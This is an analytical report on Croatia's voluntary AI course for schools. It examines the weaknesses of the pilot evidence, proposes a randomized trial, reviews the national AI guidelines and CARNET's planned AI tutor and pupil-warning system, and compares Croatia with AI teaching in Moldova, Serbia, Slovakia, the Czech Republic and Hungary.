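The teachers' comments on their lessons are more useful than the percentages. According to Dobrić, the teachers found pupils more motivated when an AI activity started from a real situation they could investigate. Their examples included projects with the local community, projects across several subjects, and making materials for pupils with special needs. Some teachers explained algorithms through computer-controlled characters in video games. This is a good choice for sixteen-year-olds, because many have already learned by trial and error when a guard in a game will notice them, and can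 try to write down the rule.

### What 135 vocational pupils thought

In April 2025, 135 pupils from 16 vocational schools answered a survey about the course. They were about 13% of the vocational pupils in the pilot. According to Cedefop, they most valued practical AI skills, a fun and relaxed atmosphere, committed teachers, ethical discussions, multimedia content and working together. Most considered the subject useful for their future occupation, general digital literacy and creativity. Some had trouble connecting it to their field or worried about AI replacing people's jobs.

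Cedefop gives no percentages, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. Even if the organisers had drawn the 135 pupils at random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, so 55% would not establish that a majority of all the vocational pupils agreed. The real margin would be wider because the eight or nine pupils from each school shared a teacher and probably sat in the same room.

It is also unclear who picked the pupils. If each teacher had to find eight volunteers for the April survey, they probably favoured pupils who attended regularly over those who often missed lessons. Pupils who had dropped out by then may not have had a chance to answer. The survey covered no primary schools or *gimnazije*, so there is no published account of what eleven- to fourteen-year-olds thought of the course.

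I would not dismiss the doubts about relevance just because only "some" pupils had them.

### How the action research worked

Action research normally goes in cycles. A teacher picks a problem, changes something in the next lessons, records what happens, and decides what to keep. For example, if pupils stop listening during a talk on the history of AI, the teacher might replace it with an escape room, then check how many pupils can put five events in order. If they enjoyed the game but remember only two of the events, the next group might get a shorter game and a timeline to fill in.

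Twenty-seven teachers from 25 schools took part in the pilot, in five mentored groups. These numbers come from CARNET's *Presentation of research results on the experimental application of the curriculum* (2025), the announcement of a webinar on 21 November 2025. Croatia's note to the Council of the European Union gives 28 teachers, from a range of school types. The difference is unexplained but doesn't affect the conclusions.

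CARNET's announcement said the webinar would cover the main findings, a statistical overview, and the focus groups' views on activities, methods and difficulties. It also listed a review of teaching approaches that encourage personalised learning, creativity and critical thinking. The announcement gives no results, and neither a full report nor the slides seem to be publicly available. As a result, teachers who join now can read the revised curriculum but cannot find out which exercises failed in the pilot or why CARNET changed a particular outcome.

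CARNET used the findings first in its document for primary years 5 and 6, published two months before the webinar, and then in the second edition.

Action research is well suited to finding practical problems in a course. A teacher who has tried an exercise with 15 pupils can tell the authors that it takes two lessons instead of one, or that nobody understood the instructions. Action research is much less suited to showing that a course works, because the teacher who designed the lesson also judges how it went. In this case, CARNET also led the project that produced the curriculum and the research on it.

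### Difficulties and what changed

According to Dobrić, teachers told the organisers that they lacked time and needed more training, teaching materials and examples of good practice. The table compares these difficulties, and the pupils' doubts about relevance, with what CARNET has done since.

| Difficulty | What CARNET has done |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | Allowed teachers to leave out outcomes, as before, but announced no extra hours |
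| Too little training | Started the "Teachers for Teachers" sessions in November 2025 |
| Too few teaching materials | Published an overview of AI tools and planned digital lessons |
| Too few examples of good practice | Included classroom examples in the "Teachers for Teachers" sessions |
| Weak connection to some pupils' occupations | Announced no specific change |

CARNET made the overview of tools at the pilot teachers' request. The other measures may not have resulted from the pilot, because CARNET had planned teacher training and digital lessons before it began.

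The examples of good practice seem to answer the teachers' request most directly. A teacher who lacks ideas for lessons will get more from them than from another list of learning outcomes. CARNET's *Register for the Teachers for Teachers webinar 12* (2026) advertised the twelfth session, which was held in May 2026 and consisted of four presentations by teachers. One explained machine learning through games, and another covered its uses in everyday life.

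CARNET has done least about the lack of time, and its crowded document for the third year of secondary school may have made the problem worse. Letting teachers skip material helps only if they know what to skip, which is another argument for a short common core.

The pupils' doubts about relevance would be fairly easy to address with examples for particular occupations. Future cooks could ask a chatbot which allergens a menu contains and check its answer against the ingredients. Future shop assistants could look at how an online shop decides which product to show first. CARNET already lets teachers adapt the course in this way, but a mathematics teacher may not know enough about a cook's work to do so.

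### Why the surveys cannot show what pupils learned

CARNET designed its research on the pilot to collect feedback on people's experience of the course, so the pilot could not have measured learning. Such feedback is the right thing to collect before revising a first edition, but it does not show that the course works.

Pupils' opinions are a poor substitute for a test, especially in this subject. A pupil who has spent a year making videos with AI may feel competent and still trust an invented quotation. Another may leave the course less confident because it taught him how often chatbots are wrong. In a survey, the first pupil would make the course look better than the second would.

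The teachers and pupils were also volunteers. A good result would therefore show what keen teachers achieve with willing pupils in small groups. Results could be much worse in a whole class with a reluctant teacher.

Measuring the course's effect would require a comparison group as well as a test at the start and end of the year, because pupils also learn about AI outside the course, if only by using it. In an invented example, pupils on the course answer 50% of the questions correctly in September and 62% in June, while other pupils at the same schools go from 48% to 57%. The course pupils improve by 12 percentage points and the others by 9, so the course may have added only 3. Even those 3 points might come from greater interest in the subject, since the pupils on the course had chosen it.

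As far as the published record shows, nobody had filled this gap by autumn 2026. Cedefop wrote about the project again in August 2026, describing the new curricula and the support for teachers, but it reported no results from tests of pupils. On the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, CARNET makes its case by citing the numbers of schools, teachers and training events, and the project's recognition by the OECD and European Schoolnet, a network of education ministries. Other countries may well copy the course because of that recognition, which makes it more important to find out what pupils get from it.

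BrAIn also carried out separate, much larger research on well-being, which did not test what the course had taught pupils. It surveyed 3,913 pupils, according to the Catholic University of Croatia's *Digital Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Increasingly Present in Education* (2026). The first phase of this research is almost certainly the source of BrAIn's recommendations on safe technology use, online violence and the balance between digital and everyday life. Croatian officials told the other EU governments that these recommendations were based on "pilot research findings", which could be mistaken for findings about the course.

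### AI projects in twelve schools around Split

The closest Croatian study that looked at pupils' work concerns a different course. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in K-12* (Lišnić, Zaharija and Mladenović, 2025) reports on a three-year pilot in twelve schools in Split-Dalmatia County. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could motivate pupils to learn programming, which is already part of the Informatics curriculum.

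Pupils took a module on developing intelligent web applications in EDIT CodeSchool, an extracurricular activity. They first had lessons with examples and exercises. Each project then had to produce a working web application in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The projects used ml5.js, a free library that lets a web page use ready-made machine-learning models, so a pupil can write a short program that reacts to camera images without training a model from scratch.

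Pupils completed 112 projects. The researchers analysed these and interviewed pupils, and concluded that AI can support the teaching of programming without extra lesson hours. The projects are stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey in one respect, because a researcher can check whether each program runs and whether the pupil used a loop or a condition correctly.

But 112 is the number of projects that pupils finished. If 130 pupils or teams had started, the result would look excellent, but if 300 had started, the projects would mostly show what the most persistent could do. The pilot would also have needed a comparison group, in addition to project analysis and interviews, to show whether the same pupils would have learned as much programming by making an ordinary game.

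The findings apply only partly to CARNET's course. They make it more plausible that Croatian pupils can build something that works with AI in an extracurricular activity, as CARNET wants third-year secondary pupils to do. But pupils around Split typed code, which CARNET's course does not require, and the study was about learning to program. It does not show whether pupils became better at spotting false claims or protecting their data, which half of CARNET's course is meant to teach.

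### What research abroad can and cannot settle

Schools in other countries also have little evidence about how to teach AI. Franz Jetzinger and Tilman Michaeli at the Technical University of Munich began a project on AI lessons in September 2022. They noted that people had developed and tried out many teaching materials, but empirical findings on how to design the lessons were still lacking. They were particularly concerned about the shortage of systematic research on how pupils learn about AI. Like CARNET, they chose action research.

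Research on AI lessons has grown since then, but a good result from another country would not show what pupils in Croatia learn. A trial usually tests a fixed series of lessons, with trained teachers and the same materials in each classroom. If pupils in such a trial learned to check a chatbot's answers, this would show that schools can teach the skill, but a teacher in Croatia may leave it out.

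Foreign studies could still save CARNET a lot of work. It could translate a test that researchers have already tried on pupils of the same age, and check with a few dozen Croatian pupils that the questions still make sense. It could also use exercises that have worked well elsewhere. The Croatian trial would then only have to find out whether those exercises work in Croatian schools, with Croatian teachers.

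### A trial that would settle the matter

CARNET could run a proper trial without denying anyone the course. New schools can still join, Bug.hr reports, and they may teach one year's part of the course in half a school year at two lessons a week. Half of these schools could therefore start in September and the other half in February.

Pupils would sign up first. A draw would then decide which schools start when. This order is important, because it makes the pupils in both groups equally keen on average, and the teachers too. The year would go like this:

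| Time | Schools that start in September | Schools that start in February |
|---|---|---|
| September | Test | Test |
| September to January | Course | No course yet |
| January | Test | Test |
| February to June | No course | Course |
| June | Test | Test |

The main result comes from the January test, when only one of two randomly assigned groups had taken the course. In June, the researchers could also see how much that group still remembered after five months without lessons.

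The trial would need about 60 schools with 20 pupils each. To detect a modest improvement of 0.3 standard deviations (4.5 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15), the researchers would need about 350 pupils if each came from a different school. But pupils at the same school share a teacher, so their results tend to be similar and each one adds less information. To correct for this, the number of pupils is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of pupils per school and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. Assuming *ρ* is 0.1, this is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The trial then needs 350 × 2.9 = 1,015 pupils, or 51 schools, and the other nine allow for schools dropping out.

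Designing the test would be harder than finding the schools. Because teachers choose among the outcomes, those in the trial would have to agree on a few that all of them cover. In its document for the third year of secondary school, for example, CARNET expects pupils to connect data quality with the results of a digital solution. Pupils could look at two sets of training pictures and predict the mistakes a classifier trained on each would make. The exercise with the trip-booking agent's log would also work as a test question.

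The researchers could test judgement by giving pupils a chatbot's answer containing six claims, three of them false, and 15 minutes to check them online. They should score pupils on the true claims as well as the false ones. A pupil who accepts all six claims before the course gets three out of six. If the course merely makes him suspicious, he may reject all six afterwards and still get three. If the researchers counted only the false claims he caught, his score would rise from zero to full marks, even though he was no better at telling true from false.

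Researchers from outside CARNET should run the trial and publish their main measure before the draw. The people marking the tests should not know which group a pupil is in, and teachers should not see the questions in advance. The researchers should also test pupils who drop out of the course, since leaving them out would make the course look more effective than it is. Each teacher should record how many lessons the group had and what they covered. Otherwise, if the results are disappointing, the researchers won't be able to tell whether the lessons don't work or half of the pupils never had them.

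If this cost 200,000 euros, which is only a guess, it would be just over 1% of BrAIn's budget. CARNET could reduce the cost by adding the questions to the long study of pupils' well-being that it is running until 2029, but would still need to hold the draw.

The result would apply to pupils who want the course and teachers who want to teach it. To find out whether a few compulsory lessons help everyone else, the ministry would need a second trial in ordinary Informatics classes in years 5 and 6. This trial would be easier to organise in some ways, because the pupils, teachers and hours are already in place. Half the schools could teach five lessons on AI in the autumn and the other half in the spring, and all the pupils would take the same short test in January.

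## How is AI already used in Croatian schools?

Far more Croatian pupils use AI to study than take the course about it. In a survey from early 2025, 40–50% of secondary pupils said they used AI tools for learning almost every day. If that share holds nationwide, 60,000 to 75,000 secondary pupils use AI this often, at least eleven times the number of pupils of all ages who took the course in 2025/26. CARNET has since published national guidelines on AI in schools and is building an AI tutor.

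### What pupils, parents and teachers said

CARNET and the Catholic University of Croatia ran the survey between January and May 2025 in 24 primary and 22 secondary schools across 16 counties. They collected questionnaires from 3,913 pupils, 924 parents or guardians and 382 teachers. They also held 92 focus groups and interviewed 22 school heads and 23 specialists such as pedagogues.

About 26% of primary pupils used AI tools for learning almost daily. The tools were mostly chatbots, which pupils used to look for information, have material explained and get help with assignments. Help with an assignment could mean asking for a hint or handing in an essay the chatbot wrote, and that difference matters more than how often a pupil uses the chatbot. Croatian schools had already faced this problem with Photomath, a Croatian app from 2014 that shows the worked solution to an equation a pupil photographs.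 Apps for solving mathematical problems are still among the tools pupils use most for school.

AI use looks similar in neighbouring Slovenia. A spring 2025 survey there found that most pupils aged 12 to 15 and most secondary pupils used generative AI, most often for schoolwork, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Almost all teenagers in Slovenia already use AI*.

Croatian teachers used AI less than their pupils did, and mainly to prepare lessons. They saw promise in personalised learning and in technology for pupils with disabilities, but wanted training, better access to tools and clear guidelines. CARNET helps with access by offering school staff licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. But teachers with a licence still need guidance on what is safe to type into Copilot, and pupils still use whatever AI tools they have on their phones.

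Pupils, on the other hand, liked having digital technology at school on average and thought they had enough support in using it. Their answers were about digital technology in general, so this does not show that anyone had taught them to use a chatbot well.

Parents had the most clearly defined fears about AI. They worried that their children would rely on it too much and stop thinking critically. They were more positive about digital technology as a whole, especially if they knew more about it and used it with their children. Familiarity may reassure parents, or parents who already like technology may be more likely to learn about it and use it with their children. Other worries included unreliable answers, superficial learning, poorer concentration and harm to children's health. In their summary, the researchers attribute these to participants generally and don't state how many pupils or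 teachers shared them.

### What the survey can show about well-being

The study, whose full title is "Use of Digital Technology and the Well-being of Children and Young People", used one round of questionnaires. Such a survey can show how common a habit is and whether pupils who have it feel better or worse than others, but not whether the habit causes the difference.

Pupils who use a chatbot every evening may sleep badly for different reasons. The chatbot may be keeping one pupil up. Another may be anxious about exams and would study late and sleep badly even without it. A third may already be lying awake and open the chatbot for company. All three could give the same answers on a questionnaire, but taking the chatbot away would help only the first.

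The figures for AI use are more reliable, but they are still estimates. Pupils reported their own habits, and some may not have counted the AI summaries that appear above search results. All the schools belonged to BrAIn, so their teachers may have been more enthusiastic than most. The range of 40–50% was published without an explanation, and might reflect differences in the type of school or the age of the pupils. Cedefop shortens "almost daily" to "daily", which slightly overstates use, and other reports are likely to repeat this. If the data are out of date, they probably understate current use, since chatbots have improved a good deal since spring 2025.

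The main study should tell researchers more. It covers the school years 2025/26 to 2027/28, according to the Catholic University of Croatia, and CARNET planned it as a longitudinal study, which normally follows the same people over time. If a pupil began using a chatbot heavily in 2026 and slept worse in 2027, the researchers could see which came first. They could also compare the pupil's answers from year to year, instead of comparing the pupil with classmates who differ in many other ways.

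This would rule out some explanations but not all, so conclusions about causes will need to be cautious even in 2028. A pupil who was in year 8 in 2025/26 changes school in the middle of the study, and a new school can affect both sleep and study habits. Such pupils are also easy to lose track of, and if those doing worst drop out, the results will make the group look healthier than it was. The study began after chatbots were already common, so it has no measurements from before pupils used them.

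### The national guidelines

CARNET wrote the guidelines with the Catholic University and the Commission for the Ethical Application of Digital Technologies, and published them on 22 April 2026, the date of its announcement, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education Published*. Croatia's note to the Council of the European Union also gives April. Cedefop gives February, most likely because it confused the guidelines with another BrAIn document, *Preporuke za primjenu digitalnih tehnologija u obrazovanju za dobrobit djece i mladih*, by Merkaš, Ciboci Perša and colleagues. Those recommendations are dated February 2026 and deal more broadly with digital technology and children's well-being.

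The main principle of the guidelines is that teachers should use AI only where it clearly adds something. Cedefop's summary gives examples such as planning lessons, adapting a task to different pupils, practising basic skills, and turning speech into text for pupils who need it. Under the guidelines, pupils should learn to use AI responsibly and openly, and heads should make sure their school uses it safely, fairly and lawfully. Parents should receive guidance so that they can understand what the school is doing and have a say in it.

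The guidelines allow AI to write tests, give feedback and analyse results, but leave the final judgement on grades to the teacher. Pupils might well agree, since 52% of the 170 secondary pupils surveyed in four countries wanted a teacher and AI to mark essays together, according to Bug.hr's *Treba li AI ocjenjivati eseje?*. That answer doesn't settle which grade counts when the AI tool gives a 4 and the teacher would have given a 3. Under the guidelines the teacher decides, but a teacher who has already seen the 4 may find it harder to give the 3. It would be better for the teacher to mark the essay before looking at the AI result.

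#### Homework and personal data

In its section for teachers, BrAIn's February guidance *Kako primjenjivati digitalnu tehnologiju u obrazovanju za dobrobit djece i mladih* (2026) advises them to make clear that pupils who use AI for schoolwork should tell the teacher and say so in the work itself. AI may help with an assignment but does not replace the pupil's own effort. Teachers should also label any material they make with AI.

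The recommendations advise teachers and pupils not to enter personal or sensitive information into chatbots. They also say AI can be useful for tasks such as grading and writing feedback, where this advice is harder to follow. An essay called "My family" may describe a father's illness or a divorce, and deleting the pupil's name does not remove those details. A teacher who wants AI feedback on essays would have to choose a less personal topic or use a tool that the school has approved for such data.

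Schools should also have their own rules on AI, and BrAIn suggests that everyone who has to follow them should help write them. According to the same recommendations, most schools already have some rules on digital technology and AI. The teachers in the survey asked for clear guidelines, so many of those rules probably do not settle everyday questions, such as whether a pupil may use a chatbot to correct the grammar in a German essay.

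Teachers should ask pupils which tools they use and try those tools with them. Parents should log in to the electronic class register with their own credentials rather than the child's, and let the child tell them about a grade before they look it up.

#### Whether the guidelines bind anyone

CARNET describes the guidelines as a framework with recommendations, and as a "living document" that it will keep updating. Cedefop reports that they also call on policymakers to provide a suitable regulatory framework, which suggests that the guidelines are not one themselves. In a note to the Council of the European Union, Croatian officials therefore overstated the guidelines' force by calling them the "first official regulatory instrument" for AI in the country's classrooms.

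The advice is not binding, so a teacher who ignores it breaks no rule unless the same act also breaks data-protection law, the EU AI Act or the school's own rules. A school could make the advice binding on its staff and pupils by writing it into its house rules. Until schools do that, a pupil may have to declare a chatbot's help in one school but not in another.

CARNET also calls the guidelines the basis for teaching the AI course. They probably matter more to teachers of other subjects, who may have thought less about AI and may have no other guidance when, for example, a chemistry class hands in suspiciously similar lab reports.

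### The tools CARNET is building

BrAIn is also developing software and buying hardware. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no public announcement that schools in general could use any of these three:

| Tool | Purpose | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual learning assistant | Tutor pupils in Croatian | Final testing in May 2026 |
| Recommendation system | Analyse pupils' results, suggest what to work on, warn adults about problems | Probably still in development |
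| National computing centre | Run AI models and store school data in Croatia | Bids invited in June 2026 |

The learning assistant is a chatbot that pupils will be able to use at any hour by typing or speaking. It already covers a wide range of subjects, and CARNET expects it to cover the whole curriculum eventually. Croatian officials told the other EU governments that it adapts to each pupil's needs and pace, while teachers set the learning goals. Pupils will get it only if they opt in and their parents consent. CARNET will not share sensitive data such as grades with it.

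Keeping grades out is sensible, but the assistant can still collect personal data. Without grades, it can adapt to a pupil only by using what he types and says. A record of the questions a fourteen-year-old was too embarrassed to ask in class may reveal more about him than a low mathematics grade. Before parents are asked to consent, they should therefore know how long CARNET keeps the conversations and whether teachers can read them.

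CARNET's *Privacy Policy* describes a portal, which CARNET upgraded under BrAIn, where schools manage consents to the use of personal data. This portal could handle parents' consent forms, but some parents will never respond, and their children may be the ones who have nobody to help them with homework.

#### A system that compares pupils and sends warnings

CARNET's planned recommendation system would search data on pupils' behaviour and results from the systems schools already use, find patterns that predict later problems, and recommend what a pupil should work on. Pupils would see how they compare with their peers. Parents, teachers and other staff would see pupils' achievements and receive an early warning when a pupil's behaviour changes unusually.

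A girl's grades might fall from 4 to 2 while she misses three Monday mornings. Five teachers may each have noticed one small thing, and a software warning could prompt the class teacher to talk to her weeks earlier. The software can't determine whether she is being bullied, looking after a sick parent or oversleeping. The warning is useful if the teacher takes it as a reason to ask, but she may end up with a label that is hard to lose if the school treats it as a finding about her.

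When pupils are compared with their peers, a fifth of them will always be in the bottom fifth, however much the whole year group improves. A weak pupil who has worked hard may therefore see no progress on the screen. It would be more encouraging to compare her with how she was doing in September.

The warnings to parents also fit badly with the February recommendations. BrAIn recommends that parents let children report their own grades and behaviour first, because this supports the children's independence and gets the family talking. An automatic message would often reach the parent before the child gets home. CARNET could solve this fairly easily by sending most warnings only to the class teacher.

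The recommendation system was most likely still unfinished when CARNET described it on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. CARNET wrote in the present tense that the system "provides personalised learning insights", but the only result listed on the same page as fully operational is a communication platform for pupils, teachers and parents.

#### A computing centre in Croatia

The third tool is a small data centre, which Croatian officials call a "Mini AI Data Center / Supercomputer". It is meant to run models adapted to the Croatian language and school system, and to keep pupils' data under national jurisdiction. It is almost certainly the computing platform for which CARNET invited bids in June 2026, at about an eighth of BrAIn's budget.

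The assistant had reached its final tests before CARNET invited bids for the platform, so CARNET must have been running the tests on other computers. If the assistant launches before the platform is in place, parents will want to know whose computers it runs on. Storing data in Croatia makes it harder for foreign companies and courts to reach, but doesn't protect it from a careless employee or a stolen password.

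### How the EU AI Act treats these tools

CARNET warns teachers in its curriculum that AI used for assessment counts as high-risk under the AI Act. This includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes to steer a pupil's learning, a description that closely fits the recommendation system. The act exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they only do minor or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and the recommendation system's purpose is more or less to profile pupils.

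The learning assistant is harder to classify. If it only explains photosynthesis when a pupil asks, it is probably not high-risk, and the main requirement under the act is to tell the pupil that they are dealing with a machine. If it tests the pupil and uses the result to choose the next exercise, it evaluates learning in order to guide it. An assistant that adapts to each pupil's needs and pace is likely to do this, so CARNET would be wise to treat it as high-risk. The computing centre is hardware and has no risk class of its own.

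Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and let people oversee the system. An EU amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). CARNET could therefore launch both systems before the duties apply. But data-protection law already applies, and the project is presented to other governments as a model of responsible AI, which is a good reason not to wait for the deadline.

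School heads who want to check a tool themselves can use a Croatian-language guide from the project EducationalAI (2026), with questions for spotting ethical and legal problems. The guide states that it does not replace a full legal assessment, which few schools could carry out.

### Teaching pupils to question AI while giving them an AI tutor

In the course, CARNET teaches pupils to check a chatbot's answers and not to depend on it, but it is also about to offer them a chatbot for every subject. These aims are partly compatible, because pupils already use chatbots for schoolwork, and for many of them the assistant would replace another AI tool rather than a book or a teacher. A chatbot that follows the Croatian curriculum may well explain a topic better than a general one that mixes in terms from American textbooks. The Council of the European Union (2026) has stressed this difference between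 general-purpose AI and tools designed for teaching.

The greater danger is that pupils will trust the assistant too much. A pupil who has learned to doubt an American company's chatbot may not doubt one from the school authorities. Pupils are usually advised to compare a chatbot's answer with a reliable source, and a twelve-year-old could reasonably conclude that the state's tutor is that source. The tutor will still make mistakes, and a pupil who needs help with fractions will find it hard to notice when it explains them wrongly.

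The introduction to tportal's *Vjerujete odgovoru koji vam daje AI?* (2026), a sponsored article tagged with CARNET's name, describes how people who used to open ten tabs now increasingly get one finished answer. This is faster and more convenient, but readers lose the chance to notice that two pages disagree. Pupils who use an AI tutor for homework lose a similar chance to check the answer unless the tutor's designers build one in. For instance, the tutor could link each explanation to a page in the textbook, or ask the pupil to attempt the problem before it helps.

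The course alone cannot deal with this, because only about one in forty pupils in the recommended years takes it. If CARNET offers the assistant to everyone, it should also offer everyone some of the lessons. An hour would be enough to start. Each class could ask the assistant twenty questions about a topic it has just finished and look for mistakes while pupils still remember the material well enough to catch them. CARNET should then publish the reported mistakes by subject. This would be slightly embarrassing, but it would teach pupils more about checking AI than an on-screen warning would.

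### Testing the assistant before a wide launch

CARNET should establish whether the assistant helps pupils learn before promoting it widely. Much will depend on how pupils use it at home, especially when an essay is due the next morning. Those who already use chatbots almost daily may prefer one that writes the whole essay to one that asks them what they think.

A draw between schools would work here, as it would for the course, with the winners getting the assistant first. The researchers should count all pupils in those schools, including those whose parents never returned the form. Pupils should take the final test without the assistant, because otherwise a good score might only reflect the assistant's answers.

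## Was Croatia first in its region?

Under most interpretations, Croatia's AI curriculum was not the first in its region. Moldova approved a national AI subject in June 2020, nearly four years before CARNET published the first edition of Croatia's curriculum, and Serbia was teaching some AI within informatics by 2022. Croatia does seem to be the first country of the former Yugoslavia with a separate, state-written AI course for both primary and secondary schools.

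### Where the claim came from

It is unclear who made the claim that Croatia was first in its region. Hina did not compare Croatia with other countries in its February report, which the Association of the Balkan News Agencies passed on to readers in the region. Official descriptions use the word "first" only about Croatia. Cedefop called the course "pioneering" and Croatia's first AI curriculum. CARNET describes the whole BrAIn project, not just the course, as "Croatia's first national, systemic initiative" of its kind.

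In their May 2026 note to the Council of the European Union, Croatian officials wrote of "the first national AI curriculum", which out of context could mean the first in any country. But in the same sentence they placed it "among the earliest such initiatives in the EU", a weaker claim than they would have made if they believed Croatia was first. The chapter on Croatia in the book *Izobraževanje v dobi generativne umetne inteligence* goes further, describing a country "positioning itself as a leader within the EU", but a leader need not have been first.

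Most likely, somebody shortened "Croatia's first AI curriculum" to "the first AI curriculum" and somebody else added the region.

The officials' weaker wording is fair if it refers to separate national courses, but generous if it refers to AI teaching in general. In a 2022 survey, UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, counted eleven countries already using a government-endorsed AI curriculum. The list included three EU members, Austria, Belgium and Portugal, but not Croatia.

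### Moldova's subject from 2020

Moldova's National Curriculum Council approved artificial intelligence as an optional subject on 25 June 2020, according to the Moldovan Ministry of Education, Culture and Research's *Inteligența artificială* (2020). The subject is for years 11 and 12, the last two of school, with 34 lessons in each. Two of the three people who wrote the curriculum came from the Technical University of Moldova and the third from a mathematics institute, whereas CARNET mostly used schoolteachers.

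Of the 68 lessons, 19 are for programming in Python, and pupils are expected to have learned the basics of programming in year 10. Deep learning gets seven lessons, more than any other topic. In the first module, pupils learn four measures of how well a model works: accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. CARNET leaves measures of error to the last year of secondary school and doesn't name any.

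Moldovan pupils spend less time on risks than Croatian pupils do. Moldova's ministry sets aside three lessons for the law, three for bias and interpreting a model's results, and three for fake news, which together make up 13% of the course. About half of the Croatian course concerns responsible use.

Moldovan teachers also have less freedom than CARNET's, who can leave out whatever doesn't suit them. In Moldova, all four modules are compulsory for anyone who takes the subject, and teachers may not change their order, because each builds on the one before. Teachers can fill ten of the 68 lessons as they like. It is therefore easier to tell what a Moldovan pupil has studied, as long as the teacher kept to the plan.

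The Moldovan subject was written more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so a teacher who followed it closely would leave out much of the AI that pupils now use. It also starts late, although the ministry allows mixed groups with pupils from year 7 up. A Croatian pupil who takes all four secondary parts gets 137 lessons, about twice as many as in Moldova, and may already have had 140 in primary school.

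Moldova's curriculum was clearly earlier than Croatia's. Its approval does not prove that many schools taught it, but the claim about Croatia concerns the curriculum itself.

### Serbia and Croatia's other neighbours

UNESCO's 2022 list included Serbia, where AI was taught within informatics rather than as a separate course. A Serbian pupil may therefore have had only a few lessons on AI, but those lessons could reach every pupil because informatics is compulsory in the last four years of basic school.

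UNESCO's list is incomplete. It omits Moldova, even though the country's ministry had approved the AI subject two years earlier. A country's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it had no AI curriculum, including for the other countries of the former Yugoslavia.

Slovenia has been revising all its school curricula, and it is unclear how much every pupil now learns about AI. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the ten cantons, Republika Srpska and the Brčko District run their own schools, so a single national AI curriculum would be very hard to introduce, but a canton could have started its own course before Croatia did. It is also unclear what schools in Montenegro and North Macedonia taught about AI by late 2026. An optional subject in a few secondary schools there could easily go unnoticed abroad, as Moldova's largely has.

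So Croatia's lead within the former Yugoslavia is likely but not certain, and it depends on leaving out Serbia's informatics lessons.

### Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Hungary

Slovakia started later than Croatia but aims to reach every pupil. In March 2026, the Slovak Ministry of Education added AI literacy to the national curriculum for basic schools. Teaching is due to begin in 2026/27 and will cover pupils up to year 9. The youngest will learn to recognise AI around them and write simple prompts with a teacher. By year 9, pupils should understand large language models and AI agents, which CARNET covers in years 3 and 4 of secondary school.

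Slovakia's Ministry of Education added AI to existing subjects instead of creating a new one. Under *AI v škole*, the plan behind the change, informatics teachers explain how AI works, while teachers of art, languages or social science have pupils use it and discuss its effects. To make room in informatics, the plan recommends moving some general digital skills to other subjects; video editing, for example, could move to art. Schools therefore don't have to find an extra hour for AI, but it has no fixed number of lessons.

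Slovak teachers also get at least two years to become familiar with AI and try it in their lessons, so many pupils had probably seen little change by autumn 2026.

Slovakia is extending AI teaching to secondary schools. A further amendment for general secondary schools took effect on 1 September 2026, and the Ministry of Education planned to add AI to vocational programmes by the end of the year. The ministry wants secondary schools to teach AI systematically from 2027/28, a year later than it originally planned. Eurydice's *Slovakia* (2025) gave 2026/27 as the starting year for both primary and secondary schools.

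The Czech example differs because its curriculum is not a state document, although the Czech government and private companies support AI dětem ("AI for Kids"), the organisation that offers it. The curriculum is free and has more than 50 lesson plans for different subjects, and AI dětem was working with over 150 schools, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026). In AI dětem's *Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Primary and Secondary Schools*, pupils learn how machine learning differs from ordinary programming, prepare data, and build and test simple AI programs. They also learn that technical systems are not neutral, because the people who make them have their own goals. In practice this is fairly similar to the Croatian course, since in both countries willing teachers choose from a set of free materials.

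European Schoolnet's *AI Education in Hungarian Schools* reported that Hungary, which already covers AI basics in the school subject digital culture, also started separate AI courses in 60 schools in autumn 2025 and planned to offer them to all vocational pupils from February 2026. Daily News Hungary's *Artificial intelligence to become a school subject in Hungary, but everybody’s concerned* described a planned nationwide rollout by the end of 2026. It is unclear how far the government carried out these plans.

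| Country | What pupils are offered | Date | Status | School years | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova | Separate AI subject | Approved June 2020 | Optional | 11–12 | 34 a year |
| Serbia | AI within informatics | By 2022 | Part of an existing subject | Unclear | No separate hours |
| Croatia | Separate AI course | First edition April 2024, full set September 2026 | Voluntary | Primary 5–8, secondary 1–4 | 35 a year, 32 in the last |
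| Slovakia | AI within informatics and other subjects | From 2026/27 | For all pupils | Basic school 1–9, then general secondary | No separate hours |
| Czech Republic | Free curriculum from AI dětem | In use by 2026 | Schools decide | Primary and secondary | None set |
| Hungary | AI within digital culture | In place by 2025 | For all pupils | 5 and 11 | No separate hours |
| Hungary | Separate AI courses | Autumn 2025 | Planned for all vocational pupils | Secondary | Unclear |

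### Croatia's own forerunner

Croatian schools had a national AI programme before CARNET's course. In December 2020, the education company STEMI and the software company Infobip announced the School of the Future. Simmonds (2020), in *STEMI and Infobip Launch AI Programme for Croatian Schools*, introduced it as the first STEM programme on AI for the country's schools. STEMI had presented it to teachers at CARNET's conference.

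Pupils formed small development teams, chose one of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and built a chatbot to help with it. STEMI's director suggested a bot that helps doctors decide which patients are most urgent. Building such a bot would be a good way to teach pupils about risk, as long as it was not used with real patients.

Martinović reports in *Croatia* that 250 schools applied for a pilot from April to July 2021, and the companies chose 60, with 1,000 pupils and 150 teachers. More than 2,000 pupils took part in the second edition, which started in January 2022. This time the organisers put pupils from different schools in the same team and had them build a chatbot for a charity or other non-governmental organisation, with free online mentoring from Infobip's staff.

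As many schools applied to join in 2021 as were teaching CARNET's course five years later. Applying takes a school much less work than teaching a year of lessons, but a lack of interested schools can't have been the main obstacle to starting earlier.

According to *Izobraževanje v dobi generativne umetne inteligence*, there was also local teaching at EDIT CodeSchool, which Split-Dalmatia County has supported since 2020 and whose pupils made the web applications in the Split study.

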